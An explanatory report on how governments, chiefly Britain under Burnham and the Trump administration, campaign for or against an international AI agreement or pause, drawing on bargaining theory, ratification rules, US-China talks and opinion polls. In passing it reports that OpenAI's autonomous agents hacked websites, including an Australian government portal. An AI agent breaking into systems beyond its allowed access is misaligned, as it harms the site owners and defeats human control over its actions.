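# Government campaigns to build public support for an international AI agreement or pause

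## What would a government campaign for an AI agreement have to win, and from whom?

A government campaign is a planned effort to raise public support for a position through speeches, publications, advertising, allied groups or chosen spokespeople. Governments have long run such campaigns for security agreements that their citizens might reject. In 1919, Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in a failed attempt to save the Versailles Treaty. Any government that wants an international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) now faces a similar task.

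At least one government wants an international AI agreement. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach an accord in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Some campaigners go further and want a pause, which is an agreed halt to developing AI above some level of capability or computing power, either for a set time or until set conditions are met. President Donald Trump, however, has made winning the AI race against China a top priority and has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

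### What there is to support

"An AI agreement" covers several different things, and a person who likes one may well dislike another.

The lightest form of agreement is a political compact, a joint commitment by governments that is not legally binding and needs no ratification. Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" looks like one. A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states, and in most countries it needs some form of domestic approval.

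Besides the legal form, a campaign has to settle the agreement's content. Under a conditional pause, development stops only when a set event occurs, such as a system crossing a danger line, or resumes only when developers meet some test. The former British AI minister Jonathan Berry has called for something close to this, binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. A ban on superintelligence, or smarter-than-human AI, has a narrower target and no end date. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued for an international prohibition "for the foreseeable future" while praising AI as a source of growth and medical advances, so people can support the ban and still be keen on AI. A pause or a ban could go into either a treaty or a compact.

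Finally, a government can ask its public to back only a negotiating position. This support is the easiest to win, because there is no text to attack yet. It also gives the government the least, because voters who are happy for talks to begin may not accept foreign inspectors in a data centre.

### Two-level bargaining

The political scientist Robert Putnam gave the standard account of why domestic opinion matters to diplomacy in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He described leaders as playing at two tables at once. They bargain with foreign governments towards a tentative deal at the international table (Level I), and they need their own side to accept it at the domestic table (Level II). Putnam calls that acceptance "ratification", which covers far more than a vote in parliament. If a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the labour unions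 refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed. AI companies might be able to block a pause in the same way by refusing to cooperate with inspectors.

A side's win-set is the set of deals that would gain the necessary majority at home in a straight yes-or-no vote. Negotiators can reach a lasting agreement only on a deal in both sides' win-sets.

Suppose two governments want to halt the training of AI systems above a certain size and have only to settle how many foreign inspections a year each country's large data centres must undergo. People in country A want many inspections because they distrust country B, while people in B want few because they resent foreign inspectors.

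| Situation | A's public accepts | B's public accepts | Deals that pass in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any campaign | 12 or more | 8 or fewer | none |
| B's government campaigns | 12 or more | 15 or fewer | 12 to 15 |
| B's campaign succeeds too well | 12 or more | 24 or fewer | 12 to 24 |
| A's public hardens a little | 14 or more | 15 or fewer | 14 to 15 |
| A's public hardens a lot | 18 or more | 15 or fewer | none |

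Diplomatic skill won't help in the first row, but in the second row a deal exists even though nobody in A has changed their mind.

A campaign can widen a win-set by making the deal look better or by making the lack of a deal look worse. Putnam stresses that people compare a proposed agreement with no agreement, so those who think they would lose little without one will accept fewer deals. Burnham's warning about losing control of AI makes having no agreement look worse, while the warning that a pause would hand the lead to a rival makes having no agreement look better.

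Governments can also win votes by offering something in return, as Jimmy Carter's White House did when it offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama Canal Treaty through. Leaders also have a veto, since a deal that would pass at home still fails if the leader won't sign it. Real negotiators lack the information in the table above. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, Putnam's main case, they were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on those talks to challenge Putnam's model. The model is much more useful for working out what a campaign is for than for predicting results.

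### When a reluctant public helps

The third row of the table is a problem for B's government, even though it looks like a success. B's public will now put up with 24 inspections, and A's negotiators can find that out and will push for 24.

The economist Thomas Schelling set out this logic in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), three decades before Putnam. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains bargaining power by giving up his freedom to pay more. Schelling thought governments do something similar with public statements that stir up opinion at home until it "permits no concessions". American negotiators used a version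 of this with Panama, when the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

The fourth row of the table shows the tactic working for A, and the fifth shows it going wrong. Schelling warned that both sides can bind themselves to incompatible terms, and then there is no deal. He also noted that democracies and dictatorships may differ in how easily public opinion can bind them. Putnam adds that an entrenched dictatorship can't credibly claim that domestic opposition limits what it can accept, which suggests that Washington could use this argument more easily than Beijing. The tactic also creates a later risk, because a public told for a year that only the toughest terms are acceptable may not forgive a compromise.

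A government that campaigns early and enthusiastically for "an agreement" weakens its bargaining position, while one that campaigns for a hard line may make agreement impossible. Putnam suggests convincing the other side that the proposed deal is sure to pass at home and that a slightly worse one would fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany, then told Chancellor Helmut Schmidt at length about his political troubles. Schmidt concluded that Carter could not lift US oil price controls immediately but could do so by 1981. For an AI campaign, this favours promoting particular terms, such as a pause with inspections on both sides, over promoting a "pause" in general.

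### Who has to say yes

Voters matter everywhere, but they rarely decide on an agreement directly. Legislators often do, under rules that depend heavily on the agreement's form.

In the United States, a treaty is the hardest route to an agreement. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the steps. The president sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee may decline to act, and the treaty can then remain there from one Congress to the next. If the treaty reaches the floor, a simple majority can attach reservations to the Senate's consent, and the other country may refuse to accept some of them. Final approval needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. National opinion matters only to the extent that it moves the committee, the majority leader and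 the last few senators needed to reach 67.

A congressional-executive agreement is also binding, but Congress approves it through the normal legislative process (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). It therefore needs the approval of the House of Representatives, but not a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Other executive agreements rest on an existing treaty, an existing statute or the president's own constitutional powers, and need no new vote. Executive agreements are common; the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* cites scholars who put treaties at less than 7 per cent of US international agreements since the Second World War era. Still, a president who promised to halt the work of private AI companies would probably need Congress to pass a law to keep that promise.

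A political compact needs no vote, but the administration may have to disclose it to Congress. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the Secretary of State has had to send it the text of non-binding instruments likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt.

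British governments have a much easier time. Under the UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, ministers lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify it if neither House objects. The Commons can delay a treaty indefinitely by objecting repeatedly, but ministers can override the Lords with a written statement. The Commons has never objected. Somers-Joce's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* recounts that the Lords did so once, over the Rwanda asylum treaty in January 2024, and the government ratified it that April anyway. If a treaty requires a change in domestic law, Parliament gets a second, more serious say. The Act does not cover non-binding instruments, so it might not apply to the Manchester Compact. Britain is unusual in not requiring Parliament's approval for treaties. *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an article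 by two committee chairs in PoliticsHome, cites evidence that 148 countries constitutionally require parliamentary approval for some or all treaties. A British prime minister with a Commons majority therefore needs public support mainly to survive the next election and keep his own party behind him.

In a few countries, voters may make the final decision. Denmark must hold a referendum before it transfers powers to an international organisation, unless five-sixths of its parliament agree, according to the Venice Commission's *Referendums in Europe*. In Switzerland, 50,000 voters or eight cantons have 100 days to demand a referendum on certain treaties, according to International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*. Whether an AI agreement would trigger such rules depends on its design. An agreement that creates an international inspectorate with real powers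 seems more likely to trigger them than one that only contains a promise to stop.

Governments also try to win support in one another's countries, because an agreement among many states has to survive the domestic politics of each. Putnam mentions British diplomats lobbying Irish-American leaders and Japanese officials visiting Congress. He thinks such pressure often helps between friendly countries but is more likely to backfire when it comes from a country seen as an adversary. A Chinese appeal to American voters for a pause might therefore reduce support for one.

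Leaders on the other side want to know whether a government wants the deal and whether it can get it approved at home. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a leader sincerely makes a promise but cannot get it approved at home, and fear of this can end a negotiation as surely as fear of cheating. Visible public support offers some reassurance that a leader can get the deal approved, but it doesn't help if the leader doesn't want the deal.

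### Support, intensity and salience

Polls usually measure support, meaning which side people take. Intensity is how strongly they feel, and salience is how much the issue matters to them when they vote or press their representatives. A person can feel strongly about AI and still vote based on rents and hospital waiting times.

Suppose 70 per cent of an electorate favour an AI treaty and 30 per cent oppose it, but only 3 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 20 per cent of the opponents. A legislator who backs the treaty would then gain the votes of about 2 per cent of the electorate and lose those of 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly common. Putnam observes that when the costs or benefits of a deal fall on a few groups, those groups have special influence over ratification. The costs of a pause would fall first on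 a few AI companies and their investors, while the benefits, if its supporters are right, would be shared by everybody.

A majority can also be less united than it looks. In 1919 some Americans thought the Versailles Treaty too harsh on the defeated powers and others thought it too lenient. Even so, Putnam reports that perhaps 80 per cent of the public and of the Senate would have accepted it with certain reservations, which were acceptable to Britain and France. Wilson refused the reservations and the treaty failed. The 80 per cent is an estimate, not a poll result, but if it is roughly right, Wilson's refusal blocked a version that a large majority would have accepted.

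A campaign may not benefit from raising salience as high as it can. Putnam argues that turning an issue into a public fight often brings in people who don't much mind if there is no agreement, which narrows the range of agreements that could be ratified. He thinks this happened to both sides over the Panama Canal. This is one reason most diplomats like secrecy. A government that needs 67 senators may have no choice but to go public, but one that needs only a signature on a compact might do better to keep quiet.

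It is hard to say how salient AI is now. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since he took office in July 2026, but his impression may reflect his own inbox more than what voters care about.

### The tools of a campaign

Speeches are the cheapest tool, but they depend on the leader's standing with the public. Putnam quotes car workers who neither understood nor agreed with a profit-sharing plan but would go along with it because their union leader wanted it. An endorsement from a leader whom half the country dislikes has the opposite effect.

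Governments use official reports to draw on the authority of experts. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, to publish its briefing letter to him. The institute described itself as "highly uncertain", which makes the letter less useful for slogans but probably more believable.

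Advertising gives a government full control over the wording, timing and audience. It suits short messages that can be repeated often, so it is poorly suited to explaining a treaty's inspection clauses.

Citizen committees are groups of prominent private people who argue for the agreement in their own name, often with quiet official encouragement. They can reach audiences who distrust the government. Governments can also bring likely opponents into the process. After Congress failed to honour part of an earlier trade deal, a 1974 US law set up private-sector committees that put industry groups in direct contact with the negotiators. Those groups then had to face the consequences of their own demands, which helped persuade them without speeches.

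A government can also build support by recruiting individual spokespeople. The most useful are validators, whose endorsement counts because they are experts or because nobody expected it, such as a general who backs arms limits. Control AI, a campaign group outside government, has tried this in Britain, where City AM reported that it gathered more than 100 parliamentarians behind stricter AI rules, with the former defence secretary Des Browne among the leading names.

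Opponents can use all of these tools in a counter-campaign, and they can also lobby governments privately, which doesn't require public support. Andrea Miotti, the head of Control AI, accuses AI companies of lobbying in private to stall regulation by claiming that regulation would crush innovation.

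## What are governments telling their publics about AI agreements now?

Britain comes closest to running a campaign for an AI agreement. Andy Burnham has been arguing for one since at least September 2026, and he can use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to continue. The United States government is campaigning against international rules. Australia, some European governments and China have all called for human control over AI, mostly in statements aimed more at other governments than at their own publics.

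### Burnham's warning

Burnham's office briefed the press before he spoke on 30 November. *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*, a Reuters article by Smout and Piper, previewed his remarks earlier that day. At his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees, he read out passages from the AI Security Institute's letter.

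Burnham's central image was a tipping point, which he used for two different things. In the statement that 10 Downing Street published, he said the world is approaching a moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. He told MPs that "we're at the tipping point" already, and that AI could become a technology that "creates significant harm", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The forecast about self-improving AI can turn out right or wrong, but "significant harm" is much vaguer and could cover anything from hacking to lost jobs.

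Burnham wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

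The institute wrote in its letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", The Straits Times reported. If the institute is right, no developer can promise today that people will be able to step in when a much stronger system goes wrong. Burnham's guardrail on control, taken literally, would then stop companies from building such systems until someone finds better techniques, which is roughly a conditional pause.

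Burnham asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. He did not ask for a pause, a limit on computing power or a penalty for companies that ignore the guardrails. Asking for so little makes tactical sense, because a loose set of principles gives the United States, a G20 member, and opponents in Britain less to object to. But a public that has heard only about guardrails may feel misled if the government later decides that it needs a halt.

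In September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister from Burnham's own party, had already written to him calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, with "a safety first approach" and no ban on innovation, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied by praising the AI Security Institute and its work with industry. The radio station Gaydio reported that Jones also wanted AI on the agendas of the G7 and the G20. Burnham has taken up the G20 proposal but not the treaty.

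### The institute as messenger

Burnham chose to read out someone else's claims rather than make them on his own authority. Ministers had been building up the institute for this kind of role for some time. When it published its first big report on AI capabilities, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised it for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of policy, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The technology news site DIGIT said the report did not aim to make policy recommendations.

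The passages Burnham read out make no recommendations either, but they go beyond test results to a judgement about where AI is heading, and he used that judgement to support a diplomatic proposal. To his credit, he also read out the institute's hedges, but they fit poorly with the phrase "a dangerous tipping point".

A sceptic could also question how independent the institute is. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak how fast their technology was moving. One can therefore argue that ministers are quoting their own staff and that the original alarm came from people who sell AI.

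The institute's best answer is that it tests the models itself, and it has the money to do so. Its budget is about eight times that of its American equivalent, which gets around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026). But companies do not always cooperate. In September, Gaydio relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute before release. Burnham's guardrail on independent checks would need more than an offer of expertise to deal with such a refusal.

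### A cyberattack as evidence

The week before Burnham spoke, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. He told MPs the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to an attack using AI tools. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

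This made an abstract warning concrete for people who depend on the department's payments. Burnham was fairly careful, saying that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence of stolen personal data. The evidence is still limited. Investigators had not established who was responsible, and Burnham gave no breakdown of the November figure, as International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* pointed out. That figure also counts reports, so it may partly reflect organisations looking harder for AI.

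A bigger problem with the argument is that people using AI to break into a ministry is little evidence that AI will escape human control, the danger the institute's letter describes. It is a reason to improve cyber defences and keep AI away from criminals, and most of the government's practical measures deal with hacking. Ministers have promised a cyber security bill, a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December and a review of every department's defences. The Budget set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A voter could support all of this and see no need for an international agreement.

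### Promising benefits, and keeping it going

Burnham paired each warning about AI with a promise of its benefits. He said AI could "transform healthcare, create good jobs and drive growth", and told MPs he did not want to leave them with the wrong impression. He asked his new Cabinet committee on AI to unlock the technology's opportunities as well as manage its risks. This makes it harder for opponents to portray him as hostile to technology. It also reflects British policy until recently. In 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to acknowledge the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). By 2025 governments were talking mostly about growth and competitiveness, as Shamir and Khullar complained in *The G7 Summit Missed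 an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025). Burnham is trying to revive the safety argument while keeping the growth argument.

His effort counts as a sustained campaign, though a recent one. On 23 September he had already promised to put AI "at the very centre" of the G20 year and to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and the Manchester summit follows on 27 and 28 November 2027. So far he has relied on speeches, press briefings and an official letter, and does not seem to have used advertising or citizen committees.

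It is too early to know whether he has changed anyone's mind. Even if a poll from the first week of December showed a rise in concern, the cause would be unclear, because the statement came in the same few days as the attack on the department and followed weeks of technology outages.

### The American case against

President Trump argues the opposite at least as persistently. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to AAP News' *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip*. He complained that the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He said his government would now say "super intelligence" and that he hoped the rest of the world would too, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

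A week later he signed an order requiring officials to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in their communications wherever the law allows, though they need not rewrite old documents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The White House wants the name to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This form of persuasion takes little effort, because every official who mentions AI repeats the message. The government's foreign broadcaster, VOA, has also started using the term. Its article *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* explains that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence", though it still uses "AI" in places. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, however, 53 per cent of the public preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent "super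 intelligence".

The new name could make it harder to campaign for a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If officials use "super intelligence" to mean today's chatbots, a call to ban superintelligence starts to sound like a call to ban ChatGPT. The White House may not have intended this, and the name could also backfire because it sounds more alarming than "artificial intelligence". Pollsters who ask about superintelligence will have to define what they mean by it.

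On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of six AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In this one-page document the companies promise:

- internal controls that watch for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats;
- a team to make sure that those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a board committee to oversee the whole arrangement.

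The accord is closer to Burnham's guardrails than the two leaders' speeches suggest, since both men want somebody independent to check the companies. But Trump calls his version "self-policing", and the text suggests only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". The accord offers worried American voters some reassurance that Washington has dealt with the problem and that a treaty is unnecessary. Joe Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023. Trump has since set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

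### The administration's reasons

The Trump administration puts competition with China first. Trump has said that limiting AI would mean ceding ground to Beijing, and he told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent arguing that frontier American labs are the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, a pause would make Americans less safe because attackers' tools would keep improving while American defences did not.

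Trump's other argument is about prosperity. He told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November that AI was the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and that he would do nothing to destroy its potential, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

The argument about defence works well against a pause that only the United States observes or that nobody can verify, but it is much weaker against one that binds China equally and includes inspections. Bessent also overstated his case when he claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked websites, including an Australian government data portal.

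Trump's tone softened in November. After meeting Xi Jinping, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". He had told the APEC summit on the same trip that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". The two positions are consistent if he objects to rules made by a large group of countries but is willing to settle a few things directly with Beijing. That would be bad for the Manchester Compact, which depends on the large group. Still, he has campaigned for his message for several months through speeches, an executive order and a signing ceremony with company heads, and every federal official has instructions to use the campaign's vocabulary.

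### Australia and Europe

The day before Trump's UN speech, Australia joined more than 20 other countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and South Africa, in a statement that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In the passages AAP News quotes, the countries ask only for oversight and respect for international law, although AAP describes Australia's effort as an attempt to slow the roll-out of AI. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, named the exploitation of children, biological weapons and loss of control as risks that would increasingly cross borders. When reporters asked about Trump's opposition, he said Australia would "wait and see" what came out of Trump's meeting with Xi.

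This looks like a cluster of announcements around one UN meeting, with no obvious plan to win Australian voters' support. If Albanese wants to campaign for that support, he could cite the break-in by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government website.

In Europe, national leaders have made their own statements about AI. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN that France did not want to repeat governments' mistakes with social networks, a comparison that most parents will understand without knowing anything about AI. The European Union endorsed the 2023 declaration alongside Britain, but by mid-2025 the European Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and the EU was considering delays to parts of its AI Act, as Shamir and Khullar describe. These decisions suggest that the Commission was more worried about falling behind than about the risks of frontier AI. But they concerned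 Europe's own rules and are over a year old, so they don't show whether the Commission would back a Manchester Compact or a pause.

### China's version of its talks with Washington

The Chinese government has told its public relatively little about an AI agreement, and most of what it has said concerns its talks with the United States. These began in September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent first discussed AI during trade negotiations, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the talks. The two governments have since described the results differently.

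| | Chinese account | US account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-US AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing models |
| Warning system | A channel for AI incidents | A direct channel for serious incidents |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | Prevent security risks and keep AI under human control | Keep humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous AI in major military actions |

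The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials and state media kept using "artificial intelligence".

The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ on a more important point. Bessent announced the understanding on military AI on American television, but VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control in general terms but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted. Neither side has published rules or a way to check compliance. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions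 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Each government can therefore tell its public that it is being responsible while giving up very little.

Chinese readers have had some explanation of what the talks are for. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian set out an agenda for the November round. It said the two countries should agree on what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents they must report and how quickly, and let more countries be heard. It also wanted consequences for a side that fails to report, which goes further than anything Burnham has asked of AI companies. It told readers that the prospects for cooperation had improved in recent months. None of this amounts to a campaign for a pause, and the agenda does not include a halt to development.

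Officials have been less forthcoming. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the new dialogue would first meet, the spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The White House had said that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News later gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* and said that both sides had confirmed it.

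It is unclear whether that meeting happened. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round as due in November, so the summit does not seem to have counted as that round. No account of a 27 November session appears to have come out of either capital by early December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December, shortly after Britain's institute is due to publish its proposed standards.

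## How much public support is there already, and how firm is it?

In the United States, where pollsters have asked most often, large majorities want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. In six Western countries, about half of adults would rather pause AI development than continue it. Support for a halt drops sharply when people can choose strict rules instead, and few voters rank AI among their most important issues. Burnham's guardrails are therefore close to what most people already want, but a government seeking a pause still has to persuade many people.

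### Slower, paused or banned

The polling firm Public First asked the most direct question about a pause when it surveyed six countries for Politico in September 2026. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, people could say either that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue for its significant benefits. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that the pause led in all six countries, with support of 45.1 to 50.8 per cent, compared with 30.6 to 39.8 per cent for continuing.

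The pause option combined two ideas, so someone content with today's chatbots might have picked it without worrying about risk. The poll also didn't offer the option of continuing under stricter rules. Public First interviewed people on 13–15 September, just as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly discussing a slowdown, so support for a pause may have been at a high point.

A few days later, a CBS News poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, asked only about the pace of development, and most adults said it was "too fast" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). People who agree on that may still disagree about what to do.

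The share of people who say AI is moving too fast also varies a lot between polls. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A September poll of registered voters found only half, according to Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026). Differences in samples and answer options probably explain more of that gap than any change in opinion.

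Gallup found a much larger majority for caution in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 per cent would keep safety rules even if AI development slowed. The word "keep" makes this easy to support, because it sounds like leaving things as they are. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that has compiled AI polls, dates the survey to September 2025.

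Some sponsors have a stake in the result. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that presses for AI regulation. It used an opt-in web panel, whose members volunteer for surveys, but it published the full wording of its questions. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so the 68 per cent doesn't measure support for either one alone. If the question named Senator Bernie Sanders, some answers will also reflect opinions of him.

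| Poll | Date and sample | Sponsor | Choice (pollster's own words in quotation marks) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, in Digi24 | 13–15 September 2026; over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Politico | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| CBS News | Published September 2026; Americans | CBS News | Whether to slow or stop development | Most prefer slowing to stopping |
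| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Published 8 October 2026; US adults | Associated Press and NORC | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | September 2025; US adults | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
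| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 US likely voters | Itself (advocacy) | Temporary ban on stronger systems, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 20% unsure |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Itself (advocacy) | Temporary ban on stronger systems, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards, 13% unsure |
| Common Dreams | September 2026; US voters | Unclear | A bill for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% support |

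### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's "ban" is a conditional pause that would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support for it was 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation and 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory standards. Most of the 63 per cent seem to have been rejecting an unregulated AI industry.

In the same survey, a much higher share, 82 per cent, agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, especially when they aren't offered an alternative. A campaigner could therefore accurately quote 82, 63 or 21 per cent as the level of support for much the same idea.

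Supporters of a pause could fairly object to the 21 per cent figure because the standards option promised guardrails that would prevent AI from evading human control, and people who accept that promise have little reason to want a ban. Voters might choose differently if they first heard the AI Security Institute's doubts about current safety techniques, but the AI Policy Institute did not test this.

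Support for banning data centres also depends on the alternative. In the institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent preferred a ban to allowing them with guardrails. The preference for rules over bans doesn't seem to be limited to Americans. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* summarises a nine-country survey as showing demand for "rules, not bans".

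### Lost benefits and China

Fewer people want to stop AI when a question mentions its potential benefits. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and 49.5 per cent disagreed. It also asked whether the potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, and 35.6 per cent agreed. That is close to the share who chose to continue development in the Public First poll, which also mentioned benefits.

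An earlier question that didn't mention AI's benefits produced a bigger majority. In 2023, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. But slowing down is milder than pausing, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning benefits. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and mention the benefits to only one half.

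Mentioning China has less effect than the Trump administration's argument might suggest. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In an earlier Axios Harris poll that did not mention China, a similar share, 77 per cent, wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower (The Daily Beast, 2025, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*).

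In Gallup's survey, though, 79 per cent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 per cent also wanted to keep the safety rules, at least 59 per cent wanted both. Opponents of a pause can argue, with some justification, that these people haven't had to choose between the two.

Public First asked people to choose between safety and keeping up on AI. In Britain and Canada, 53 per cent would let their country fall behind for the sake of safety. Almost half of Trump's 2024 voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A majority still favoured caution, but a much smaller one than in the Fox and Gallup polls.

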